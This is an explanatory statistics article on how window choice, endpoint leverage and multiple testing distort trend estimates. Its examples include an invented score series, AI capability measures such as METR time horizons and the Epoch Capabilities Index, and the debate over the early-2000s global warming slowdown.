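# How the choice of time window changes a trend estimate, and how to fix reporting windows in advance

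## Trends, windows and endpoints

A trend estimate measures how fast something has been changing, in units such as degrees per decade or per cent per year. The period of data used in the estimate is its *window*, and the first and last observations in the window are its *endpoints*. Different windows on the same data give different trends, sometimes very different ones, and analysts often choose the window by judgement alone.

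Climate scientists know the problem well, because global warming seemed to slow around the turn of the century if one measured the trend from certain years. The problem now matters for artificial intelligence too, because arguments about how soon AI systems will do a given kind of work rely on a few charts of capability against time. The claim that "progress has accelerated" compares two slopes, so it depends on the window chosen for each.

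### Signal, noise and slope

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, write each observation as x = f(t) + e, where f(t) is the signal, or expected value at time t, and e is noise that averages zero. The *trend* is the rate at which the signal changes. We can't observe the signal directly, so noise affects every estimated slope and can make the trend appear to change even when the signal is a straight line. In temperature records, the noise is short-term variability such as El Niño. In AI test scores, it includes random variation between runs and in the selection of tasks.

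The two usual ways to estimate a slope are to subtract the first value from the last and divide by the time between them, or to fit a line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The World Bank's *Methodologies* uses a fitted rate wherever the series is long enough and an endpoint rate for certain demographic indicators such as population. The endpoint rate ignores every value between the first and last. This does little harm in a smooth series, but in a noisy one, all the noise in those two values affects the estimate.

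When a quantity grows by a constant factor, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the analyst fits the trend line to the logarithms. Suppose a quantity measures 4, 8, 8 and 32 at half-year intervals. The base-2 logarithms are 2, 3, 3 and 5, and the least-squares line through them rises by 0.9 per half-year. Each unit of base-2 logarithm is one doubling, so the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double at the fitted rate, is 6 / 0.9, or about 6.7 months. The endpoints alone give three doublings in 18 months, a doubling time of 6 months. With natural logarithms and a slope of b per year, the doubling time is 0.693 / b years, so doubling the slope halves the doubling time. UNCTAD's *Calculation methods* converts the same slope into an annual growth rate, exp(b) − 1.

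### One small series, several answers

The scores below are invented. The signal rises by exactly 10 points every year, from 10 to 80, and the noise added to it is 0, +2, −1, +1, +8, −6, −1 and −2.

| Year | Score | Slope over the latest three years | Slope since year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 22 | | |
| 3 | 29 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 41 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 58 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 54 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
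| 7 | 69 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 78 | 12.0 | 9.6 |

A *fixed window* has set dates, such as years 1 to 4, where the fitted slope is 10.0. A *rolling window* has a set length and moves forward, as in the third column, where the slope varies between 5.5 and 14.5 around a true rate of 10. An *expanding window* has a set start and a moving end, as in the last column. Its slope becomes stable, but old data come to dominate it, so a real change in year 7 or 8 would hardly show.

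In this example, years 1 to 4 are the *baseline window*, the earlier period with which we compare a recent one. If the recent window starts in year 5, its slope is 7.5. If it starts in year 6, its slope is 12. The *slope ratio* is the recent slope divided by the baseline slope, here 0.75 or 1.2. Moving the start by one year therefore changes a 25% slowdown into a 20% acceleration. This is because year 5 happens to be 8 points above the signal, which makes a line starting there flatter, while year 6 is 6 points below it, which makes the line steeper.

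The result also depends on the baseline window. Including year 5 raises the baseline slope to 11.5, which reduces the acceleration ratio to 1.04.

A *breakpoint* is the date at which a fitted trend may change slope. Two lines fitted separately on either side of it can also jump at the join, which is easy to overlook when comparing slopes. In the invented series, the baseline line extended forward reaches 60.5 in year 6, while the steep recent line starts at 55. Even in year 8 the series stands at 78, below the 80.5 that the old trend would have given. If the two segments have to meet at year 6, their slopes are 9.7 and 9.0, and the apparent acceleration disappears. Segments that meet at year 5 still show a false slowdown, from 10.7 to 7.9. Rahmstorf and colleagues prefer joined segments for global temperature, where they suspect that a sudden jump is physically implausible, but there is no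 such physical argument for AI capability.

### What the AI series measure

The *time horizon* comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks drawn mostly from software work and ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times each. For each model they fitted the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets the steepness, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When t equals h, p is one half, so h, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long an AI can work on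 its own. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release date gave a doubling time of about seven months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than something built into the method.

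Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon, because an unluckily hard batch of tasks lowers every model's horizon together and so affects the slope less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. These findings suggest that the slope is robust to measurement error, but they don't address the choice of window, which is a separate source of error.

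A *capability index* combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests with scored questions) into one score. A single benchmark distinguishes models only over a limited range, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by modelling each score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The paper fits this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ECI's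 trend is measured in points per year, without taking a logarithm, because the underlying capability score already rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. The AI company Anthropic has its own index (AECI), and METR found a slope ratio of 1.9 on it from October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The ECI also shows why a jump can be worth keeping in a trend model. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The ratio is about 2.3, but it compares two groups of models and not strictly two periods, because the non-reasoning line continues to February 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that separate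 lines for the two groups, with a one-off jump as well as a steeper slope, predicted later data best on three of four metrics. Forcing those lines to meet would have put some of the jump into the slope.

Both measures share a weakness that changing the window cannot fix. They compare the sizes of gains, which requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. Nguyen and Fithian give the example that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slope ratio therefore applies only to the scale on which it was computed. For example, when the logarithm of the horizon rises at a steady rate, the horizon in hours accelerates.

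### Why these series are hard to fit

Kwa and colleagues' six-year trend rests on only 12 *frontier models*, meaning models that scored higher than every earlier one when they appeared. This rule also filters noise unevenly, because a model that gets a lucky score enters the series and raises the score the next one must beat, while a model with an unlucky score may never enter. Applying the rule to the invented series removes year 6, because its score of 54 is lower than the earlier 58. The slope from year 5 then drops from 7.5 to 6.5.

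Companies also release models at uneven intervals. On the ECI, more than eleven months separate GPT-4 from the next frontier model, Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher, while the 90% interval around GPT-4's score is about 9 points wide. Two years after GPT-4, o3 followed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 16 days. An ordinary least-squares line counts each model equally, so a few months with many releases can affect the trend more than a year with few. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster. When it repeated its analysis on values interpolated day by day, its main conclusions held.

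Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and by early 2026 METR had too few tasks that the best models failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real. METR had already enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks that January, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost every task. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR's update that month added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows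 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Adding tasks can also change the estimates for older models. In the January revision, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which steepens any trend line drawn through them. The newest point in the window, which people most want to interpret, is thus often the least certain.

### Choosing a window and choosing a result

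Choosing a window is not necessarily dishonest. Every estimate has to cover some period, and different periods can have different trends. *Frontiers in Decadal Climate Variability* (National Academies, 2016) reports a low or negative trend in global temperature from about 1945 to 1975 and a clear upward trend over the longer record. Both are correct, and a reader who sees the dates can tell what each one measures.

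Problems arise when an analyst chooses a window for the slope it gives. Someone who wants an acceleration from the invented series can start in year 6, and someone who wants a slowdown can start in year 5, without either making an arithmetical mistake. The same thing happens without any bad intent when an analyst sees a bend in a chart, puts the breakpoint there and then tests whether the bend is real. Rahmstorf and colleagues compare this to throwing dice. Two ones on a single throw of two dice are mildly suspicious, since fair dice do that on average once in 36 throws, but the chance of getting two ones at least once in 25 throws is about a half. Making many comparisons and judging the most striking as if it were the only one is called *multiple testing*. A search over start dates is an example, even if the analyst publishes only one.

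*Preregistration* means publishing a dated, unalterable statement of what the analyst will measure and how, before the results are known. This prevents the analyst from choosing a window based on the results. For a trend, the statement names the metric, the rule for which models count, the window, the baseline window, any breakpoint and the fitting method. The window can be fixed, rolling or expanding, provided the rule leaves nothing to decide later. Epoch AI partly did this when it pre-selected a six-month forecasting distance as its main yardstick for comparing curves, but it stated that choice in the same report as the results, which gives outsiders less to check than a statement published beforehand.

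A registered window can still be a poor choice. In the invented series, an analyst who had registered a comparison of years 5 to 8 with years 1 to 4 would have reported a slowdown in good faith and been wrong. Registration would only have prevented them from switching to year 6 after seeing the result.

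## How far one endpoint can move a trend

In the invented series, moving the start of the recent window by one year changed its slope from 7.5 to 12 points a year, mostly because of one noisy value at the edge of each window. The effect of a given error in an endpoint value can be calculated from the slope formula, and for evenly spaced data it depends only on the number of points.

### The slope as a weighted sum

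Let yᵢ be the observation at date tᵢ, let t̄ be the average date in the window, and let S be the sum of the squared distances (tᵢ − t̄)². The least-squares slope is then

b = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄) / S.

Each observation's weight in the slope estimate is proportional to its distance from the average date. An observation at the average date has no effect on the slope (Carnegie Mellon University, *Lecture 20*, 2015), and the observations at the ends of the window have the largest weights. Weights are negative before the average date, so a score that is too high lowers the slope if it comes early and raises it if it comes late.

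With n points one step apart, the last point lies (n − 1)/2 steps from the average date, and S works out at n(n² − 1)/12. Dividing the first by the second gives the last point's weight:

6 / (n(n + 1)).

An error of one unit in the last of n equally spaced observations changes the least-squares slope by 6/(n(n + 1)) per step. For ten points the change is 0.055, nine times the size of the change caused by the same error in either of the two middle points.

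The formula reproduces the slope of 7.5 estimated from years 5 to 8 of the invented series. The four points in this window have weights of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The noise of +8 in year 5 lowers the estimate by 2.4 from the true slope of 10, and the noise in the other three years together lowers it by only 0.1 more.

The same weights give the standard error, the typical size of the slope's error when every observation is noisy. If the noise is independent from one point to the next and has standard deviation σ, the variance of the weighted sum is σ²Σwᵢ², which equals σ²/S. The standard error is therefore

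σ√(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

For large n this shrinks roughly as n to the power −3/2. Going from ten points to five multiplies it by about 2.9.

### A score that is too high by a factor of two

Suppose a new model appears every three months and the true doubling time is 5 months, so the base-2 logarithm of the score rises by 0.6 with each model. Suppose also that the last score is wrong by a factor of two, which is an error of one unit on the log scale, and that all the others are exact. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include a larger error.

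| Points in window | Change in slope per step | Doubling time if last score is twice too high | Doubling time if last score is half the true value | Standard error of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.9 months | none (falling) | 1.41σ |
| 3 | 0.500 | 2.7 months | 30 months | 0.71σ |
| 5 | 0.200 | 3.75 months | 7.5 months | 0.32σ |
| 10 | 0.055 | 4.6 months | 5.5 months | 0.11σ |
| 20 | 0.014 | 4.9 months | 5.1 months | 0.04σ |

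With ten points, the bad score changes the estimated doubling time from 5 months to 4.6, a difference few readers would care about. With five points the estimate falls to 3.75 months, and with only the last two it falls to 1.9. The errors are asymmetric because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope. When the slope is close to zero, a small further drop pushes the doubling time towards infinity, so a short window can produce a very long doubling time as easily as a very short one.

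In practice every score is noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of half a doubling, slopes within two standard errors of the true slope give doubling times from 4.2 to 6.1 months with ten points, and from 3.3 to 10.6 months with five. The five-point range is still too narrow, because the analyst has to estimate σ from the same five points, with only three degrees of freedom left after fitting the line. The usual 95% interval then extends 3.2 standard errors each way instead of two.

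Acceleration is harder to show than a single trend because it requires comparing two slopes. If an analyst splits a ten-point series in half and fits each half separately, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is about four times that of the slope through all ten points. Data that are good enough to estimate the average trend can therefore be far too weak to show that the trend has changed.

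Lengthening the window reduces a trend's standard error more than releasing models more often. Fitting twenty models instead of ten over the same period reduces the standard error by about a quarter. Doubling the window at the original release rate reduces it by nearly two thirds. Environmental scientists use the same calculation when they plan monitoring stations. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) found that the error of a trend falls with the number of years of monthly data, again to the power −3/2, and warned that many environmental trends would take decades to detect.

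### When the noise is correlated

The formula for the standard error assumes that the noise in each point is independent of the noise in the next. In many series, however, high values tend to follow high values. Several neighbouring points then pull one end of the line in the same direction, and their errors do not cancel.

Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that, in a long series, a correlation of φ between successive noise terms multiplies the trend's standard error by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which is 1.73 when φ is 0.5. They count a trend as detectable when its estimate has a 90% chance of exceeding two standard errors. For monthly noise of 10% and a trend of 5% per decade, detection takes 16.3 years if the noise is independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5.

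An analyst who ignores the correlation also reports too small an error. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, simulated series of 100 points with no trend. With a correlation of about 0.5, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them about 30% of the time. Kirchner also plots a trendless series, with a correlation of 0.9, that seems to fall for a while and then climb, so anyone looking for a change of trend would find one.

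These figures are for long series, and the effect is weaker in short ones. For ten points and a correlation of 0.5, the slope formula gives a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.73. Ten points are also too few to measure the correlation, since by Kirchner's formula the estimate would have a standard error of about a third. AI scores probably have correlated noise. Models released close together are tested on the same tasks, often at the same level of difficulty, and many come from the same company. If a few hard tasks are easier than their ratings suggest, every recent model's score will be too high. In the ten-point example, if the last two scores are both too high by a factor of two, the doubling time falls to 4.3 months.

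### Uneven spacing and annualised rates

A point far from the others in time affects the trend more than the formula for equal spacing implies. Suppose five models are released in months 0, 3, 6, 9 and 24, with a true doubling time of 5 months. If the last score is double its true value, the fitted doubling time is 4.1 months. If the five models were spread evenly over the same two years, it would be 4.3 months.

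The difference in slope is modest, but the charts look more different because a least-squares line tilts towards an isolated point. In the uneven series, the line is only a tenth of a doubling from the bad score, compared with four tenths in the even series. A reader looking for points far from the line would therefore miss the bad score in the uneven series.

Annualising growth over a quarter also magnifies errors, and the result can be mistaken for a measurement over a full year. A quantity that doubles every 5 months grows 1.5-fold in three months and 5.3-fold in a year. If the latest score is double its true value, the three-month growth appears to be about threefold. Raising that to the fourth power gives yearly growth of 84-fold, which is 16 times the true figure. Comparing the same score with the one from twelve months earlier gives 10.6-fold growth, which is only twice the true figure.

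### Why the latest record is likely to be lucky

Keeping only frontier models favours those that scored high by luck. This biases the trend only if the selection is stronger at one end of the window than at the other. If all the scores were too high by the same factor, the slope would not change.

A trend can easily look steeper than it is when more companies start releasing models. Suppose a ten-point series has one model at each date in the first half and four equally capable models at each date in the second half, with only the highest score counted. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of four scores is on average about one standard deviation above the truth. If that standard deviation, σ, is again half a doubling, the average fitted slope rises from 0.60 to 0.68 doublings per step, and a true doubling time of 5 months is estimated as 4.4 months.

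Luck also affects how long a model stays at the end of the series. In the quarterly example, a model with an exact score loses the record to its successor after three months. If its score is double its true value, the next model falls short of it despite being more capable, and the record lasts six months. A model that scores half its true value never becomes a frontier model. A chart drawn on an arbitrary day is therefore more likely to end with a lucky model than an unlucky one, and the endpoint has the largest weight. Publishing a new trend whenever a model breaks the record makes this worse.

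A global temperature trend calculated through 2016 would have ended on an unusually high point. In most data sets, 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new record, the first time three record years had come in a row. Rahmstorf and colleagues judged that El Niño had almost certainly raised the 2016 value, so they expected 2017 to be cooler. They looked for a change of trend in five data sets running to 2016 and found none after 1980.

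### Smoothers at the end of a sample

Some analysts try to avoid choosing a window by drawing a smooth curve through the data and reading the current trend from its last stretch. They still implicitly choose a window, because a smoother estimates the trend at each date from the observations around it. At the end of a series, those observations are all on one side.

The Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics, chooses trend values gₜ for a series yₜ that minimise

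Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λΣ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]².

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in slope. If λ is zero, the trend equals the data, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016) applies the filter to US stock prices. When the filter uses the whole series, the trend is almost flat through the 2000s, and the crash of 2008 appears as a temporary dip. When each trend value uses only the data up to its own date, the trend rises in booms and falls in recessions. The data available in early 2009 did not include the later recovery, so the filter assigned much of the fall to the trend.

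A simpler smoother shows why this happens. Suppose the slope at each date comes from a straight line fitted to the five nearest points. For a date in the middle of the series, that date's own score is the third of the five and has zero weight in the slope. For the newest date, its own score is the last of the five and has a weight of 0.2, the largest of any point. Once two more models have appeared, that date is in the middle of its five points, so its score no longer affects the slope there.

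Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much estimates of the US output gap change when they are recomputed with later data. The output gap is the percentage difference between an economy's output and its trend, and central banks use it to judge whether an economy is overheating. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, Orphanides and van Norden compared the gap computed from the figures available at the time with the gap computed from data published in 2000. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.49 and opposite signs in 41% of quarters. The typical revision was 1.8 percentage points, slightly more than the typical size of the final gap.

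Most of the revision came from the arrival of later quarters and would have occurred even with perfect data. Statistical agencies revise their output figures, so Orphanides and van Norden tested the effect of those revisions by running the filter on the final figures but cutting the series off at each quarter in turn. The correlation with the final gap rose only to 0.55.

Replacing the filter with a straight line did not solve the problem either. US growth slowed over the period, so a line fitted in real time kept projecting the older, faster growth, and the estimated gap had the wrong sign in 49% of quarters. Of the eight methods, a line with a change of slope at the end of 1973 did best on this measure, at 22%. But that line was given the date of the break and used it from 1977 onwards. An analyst looking for a very recent change in AI progress has no such date.

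Hamilton recommends replacing the Hodrick-Prescott filter with a regression that predicts a value from four observations about two years earlier, and treating the prediction error as the cyclical part. In *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, a comment on Hamilton's paper, Moura (2022) shows that this regression also creates patterns of its own when applied to a random walk. A different smoother produces different artefacts, and it does not supply the observations missing after the end of the series.

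### Checks, and what they miss

The simplest check is to refit the line without the first point, and then without the last. Another option is the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all possible pairs of points. One bad endpoint affects only the pairs that include it, so the median often barely changes. The table applies these checks to series with a true doubling time of 5 months and no errors except those listed. In the last row, the scores are correct, but progress speeds up to a doubling time of 2.5 months after the seventh model.

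| Series | All points | Without first | Without last | Theil–Sen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points, last score twice too high | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ten points, last two scores twice too high | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Five points, last two scores twice too high | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Ten points, pace doubles after the seventh | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Dropping the last point works perfectly in the first row but changes nothing in the third, because the remaining bad score becomes the endpoint. Carnegie Mellon University warns that removing one outlier from a cluster may hardly change a model even when removing the whole cluster would change it a great deal, and that there are too many possible groups to try them all. For a trend, it makes sense to also try dropping the last two or three points together, particularly if they share a developer or a test version.

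In a five-point series with ordinary independent noise, dropping the last point typically moves the slope by a full standard error of the original estimate, so a large change is not proof of a bad score. The new slope also deserves no more trust than the old one. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, point out that the most extreme points carry the most information about a slope, so removing one can greatly reduce precision. Dropping the last of five points raises the standard error by 41%. The refitted slopes are best reported beside the original to show how much the estimate depends on each end.

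Leverage puts a number on that dependence before anyone looks at the scores. It is the share of a point's own value that goes into the fitted line at that point, and for a straight line it equals

hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / S.

A leverage of 1 means the line must pass through the point. The last of ten evenly spaced points has a leverage of 0.35, and the last of five has a leverage of 0.60. If there are only two points, each has a leverage of 1. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying particular attention to any point whose leverage exceeds 2p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of points. A straight line has two coefficients, so the threshold is 4/n.

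That rule is of little use for an evenly spaced trend. The leverage of an endpoint is (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1)), which is below 4/n for every n, so the rule never flags an endpoint. It does flag the isolated model in month 24 of the uneven series, whose leverage of 0.90 is above the limit of 0.80. The rule picks out points that are unusual compared with the rest of the design, and high leverage is normal at the ends of a short window. An endpoint's leverage is still worth reporting when the rule doesn't flag it.

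Leverage also depends only on dates, so it is the same for an accurate score and a wildly wrong one. Hoaglin and Welsch therefore pair it with the Studentized residual, which is the gap between a score and the line fitted without it, divided by the expected error. Leaving the score out of the fit prevents a high-leverage point from pulling the line towards itself, but this method has the same trouble with clusters as dropping one point at a time.

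The Theil–Sen slope does better against clusters of bad scores when they are a small part of the window. In a large sample, it tolerates arbitrary errors in up to about 29% of the points. Two bad scores out of ten are within that limit. Two out of five exceed it, and in the third row the Theil–Sen slope is almost as wrong as the least-squares slope. With three evenly spaced points the two slopes are always equal, so Theil–Sen offers no protection in the shortest windows, where a bad endpoint distorts the slope most.

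Because the Theil–Sen slope resists the pull of a few points, it is slow to reflect a real change. In the last row of the table, it gives a doubling time of 4.3 months when the current one is 2.5, which is further off than the least-squares estimate. A gap between the two estimates shows that a few points are pulling the least-squares line. Only testing later models, or retesting the same ones, can show whether those points are lucky scores or the start of a faster trend.

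These checks also do not account for how the window was chosen. If an analyst tried many windows and kept the one with the most striking trend, multiple testing adds an error that refitting the chosen window will not reveal.

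## False changes of trend from searching for a window

An ordinary significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a slope as unusual as the one in a given window. That probability is correct only if the analyst chose the window without regard to its slope. Searching a series for its flattest stretch breaks that condition and is a form of multiple testing.

The supposed pause in global warming after 1998 is a well-documented example. A strong El Niño made 1998 unusually hot, so trends measured from that year could still look nearly flat a decade later. *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context* (Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2018) found 224 journal articles that referred to a "pause" or "hiatus" in their title or abstract. Only 90 gave both the dates and the data set, the minimum needed to repeat the calculation. The start dates in those 90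 ranged from 1995 to 2004, usually with little or no justification. Most early articles used these terms to mean that warming had stopped, while later ones often used them to mean only that it had slowed.

### How often chance produces a slow stretch

Rahmstorf and colleagues tested other scientists' claim of a significant slowdown in 2001–2014. They measured the trend and the scatter of annual temperatures from 1972 to 2000. They then generated 10,000 artificial series running from 1972 to 2014, each with that trend throughout and random noise of the same size as the measured scatter. They counted how many series contained at least one 14-year stretch that warmed as slowly as 2001–2014 had. They repeated this for 2000–2012, with 13-year stretches.

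They used two data sets, Britain's HadCRUT4 and NASA's GISTEMP. HadCRUT4 shows less recent warming because it has a large gap in the Arctic, the fastest-warming region. GISTEMP fills that gap by interpolation. Trends in the table are in °C per decade.

| Data set | Window | Baseline trend | Trend in window | Chance for one window picked at random | Chance of at least one such window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
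| HadCRUT4 | 2001–2014 | 0.172 | 0.030 | 2% | 31% |
| GISTEMP | 2001–2014 | 0.173 | 0.074 | 7% | 73% |
| HadCRUT4 | 2000–2012 | 0.177 | 0.056 | 6% | 65% |
| GISTEMP | 2000–2012 | 0.179 | 0.103 | 16% | 96% |

The fifth column is calculated from the standard-error formula for a slope. The noise in HadCRUT4 has a standard deviation of 0.103 °C, which gives a 14-year slope a standard error of 0.068 °C per decade. The trend for 2001–2014 is 2.1 standard errors below the baseline, and a 14-year window picked at random would have a trend at least that far below it slightly less than 2% of the time. Rahmstorf and colleagues also put the chance at under 2% for HadCRUT4, and at under 10% for GISTEMP.

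The period 2001–2014 is one of 30 possible 14-year windows between 1972 and 2014, and it was not chosen at random. If the slopes of these windows were independent, the chance that at least one would be as slow as the HadCRUT4 trend for 2001–2014 would be 44%. Because the windows overlap, their slopes are related, and the simulated chance is 31%. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy for multiple testing, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 57% here. It is simple and safe, but too severe when the windows overlap this much.

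In the last row of the table, for GISTEMP, 96% of the series with an unchanged trend had a stretch that warmed as slowly as 2000–2012. It would have been statistically significant if the real record had not contained one.

Even these percentages overstate the evidence for a slowdown. The simulations fixed the window at 14 years, although someone also chose that length after seeing the data. If the length can be anything from 10 to 20 years, 43 years of data contain 319 possible windows. The simulations also used independent noise, and correlated noise would produce slow stretches more often. But a probability of 31% does not prove that the trend stayed the same. Rahmstorf and colleagues accept that a change could have occurred that was too small to emerge from the noise.

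### Lines that do not meet

Many analysts who reported a slowdown also fitted one line up to about 2000 and a separate line afterwards, without requiring the two to meet. Two separate lines have four coefficients, compared with two for a single line, because they can differ by a jump as well as in slope. An analyst who compares only the slopes and finds them significantly different has ignored the jump, which also improved the fit.

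The Chow test counts both additional coefficients. Let R₁ be the sum of squared errors around a single line, R₂ the total around the two separate lines, and n the number of observations. The test statistic is

F = ((R₁ − R₂) / 2) / (R₂ / (n − 4)).

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit per additional coefficient, and the denominator is an estimate of the noise. In the invented series of eight scores, splitting after year 4 gives slopes of 10 and 7.5. R₁ is 102.7 and R₂ is 78.5, so F is 0.62. If the trend had not changed, F would be at least this high 58% of the time, so the apparent slowdown is not evidence of a change.

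A Chow test that splits the same series after year 5 gives a p-value of 0.11, although the two slopes, 11.5 and 12, are almost equal. The p-value is this low because the second line starts 11.5 points below where the first would have been. A low p-value in a Chow test can therefore indicate a jump without any change of slope.

Rahmstorf and colleagues tested a split at 2001 and obtained a p-value of 0.0635 with HadCRUT4 and 0.295 with the data set from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Both are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They were calculated as if 2001 had been chosen in advance, so correcting for the search would raise them further. When the researchers required the trend lines to meet in 2001, the change of slope did not reach even 80% confidence in any of five data sets.

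The jump also affects the size of the trend. Risbey and colleagues calculated trends from 1998 with HadCRUT3, the predecessor of HadCRUT4. For end years from 2008 to 2012, a line fitted separately from the earlier trend was almost flat, while a line that had to join the earlier trend rose by more than 0.1 °C per decade. With the separate line, much of the warming appeared as a jump at 1998, so they argue that an analyst who fits a separate line should report that temperature jumped and then stayed flat.

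### Other stretches of the same length

Another way to judge a slow period is to compare it with the rest of the real record. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2015), in *On the definition and identifiability of the alleged “hiatus” in global warming*, collected the periods that 40 articles had treated as the hiatus and compared the trends in those periods with all trends of the same lengths since 1951, 1964 or 1976. The hiatus trends fell within the overall range, though towards its lower end for the two later starting dates. In seven of the 40 articles, the supposed hiatus showed statistically significant warming.

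Falling within the range is weak evidence, because the comparison record ran to 2012 and so included most of the disputed years. In a second, more informative exercise, Lewandowsky and colleagues asked what a scientist looking back from each year between 1984 and 2014 would have found. Warming over the previous 17 years was always significant. Warming over the previous 14 years was not significant 10 times, and over the previous 13 years, 13 times. By the definitions in the literature, the climate had "paused" for 30% to 43% of a period in which it warmed by 0.6 °C. With windows shorter than 12 years, which a third of the articles used, almost any period would have counted as a pause.

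Rahmstorf and colleagues summarise the work of another team, which tested four data sets running to 2014 and found that the rate of warming over about the last 15 years of data was not appreciably different from the rate before.

This does not settle whether the pause was a reasonable conclusion at the time, since researchers writing in 2011 did not have the data of 2016. Older data sets understated recent warming because they covered the Arctic poorly and because the shift from ships to buoys biased ocean measurements low. The change from HadCRUT3 to HadCRUT4 in late 2012 alone raised the trend since 1998 by about 0.05 °C per decade.

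Risbey and colleagues archived the successive versions of each data set and repeated the tests with the version that existed in each year. They generated 1,000 artificial series for each combination of end year and window length. With the old HadCRUT data and separate trend lines, fewer than 5% of the series matched the observed trend in a few windows of 13, 14 and 16 years. The lowest figure was 4%, and the trends in neighbouring windows were not unusual. A few such results are unsurprising when so many windows are tested. With joined trend lines, the figure never fell below 10%, even in the old data. Better statistics would have been enough to avoid the mistake at the time, without better temperature data.

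These studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent. But the other team reached the same conclusion from its tests, and so did an entirely separate group of statisticians who reviewed the question in 2024.

### The case for a real slowdown

In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (2016), Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues argued that the slowdown was real and that scientists largely understood its causes. They calculated trends over overlapping windows of 15, 30 and 50 years instead of using one start date. In all three of their data sets, the 15-year trend ending in 2014 was lower than the 30-year and 50-year trends. Satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere, which cover nearly the whole globe, also showed a slowdown.

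Their main explanation was the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation, a slow swing in Pacific temperatures that was then in its cool phase, with contributions from volcanic eruptions and the sun. Climate models produce such swings at random times, so the average of many runs does not reproduce any particular swing. But in 10 of 262 runs, the simulated Pacific happened to be in the same phase as the real one, and those runs showed the slow warming.

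Fyfe and colleagues also objected to the baseline window. An earlier study had found no slowdown relative to 1950–1999, but that period includes decades when sulphate pollution offset much of the warming from greenhouse gases. Its warming trend is therefore low, which makes later warming look normal. They preferred 1972–2001, when the human influence on climate grew fairly steadily, and found that warming in 2001–2014 was significantly slower than in that period.

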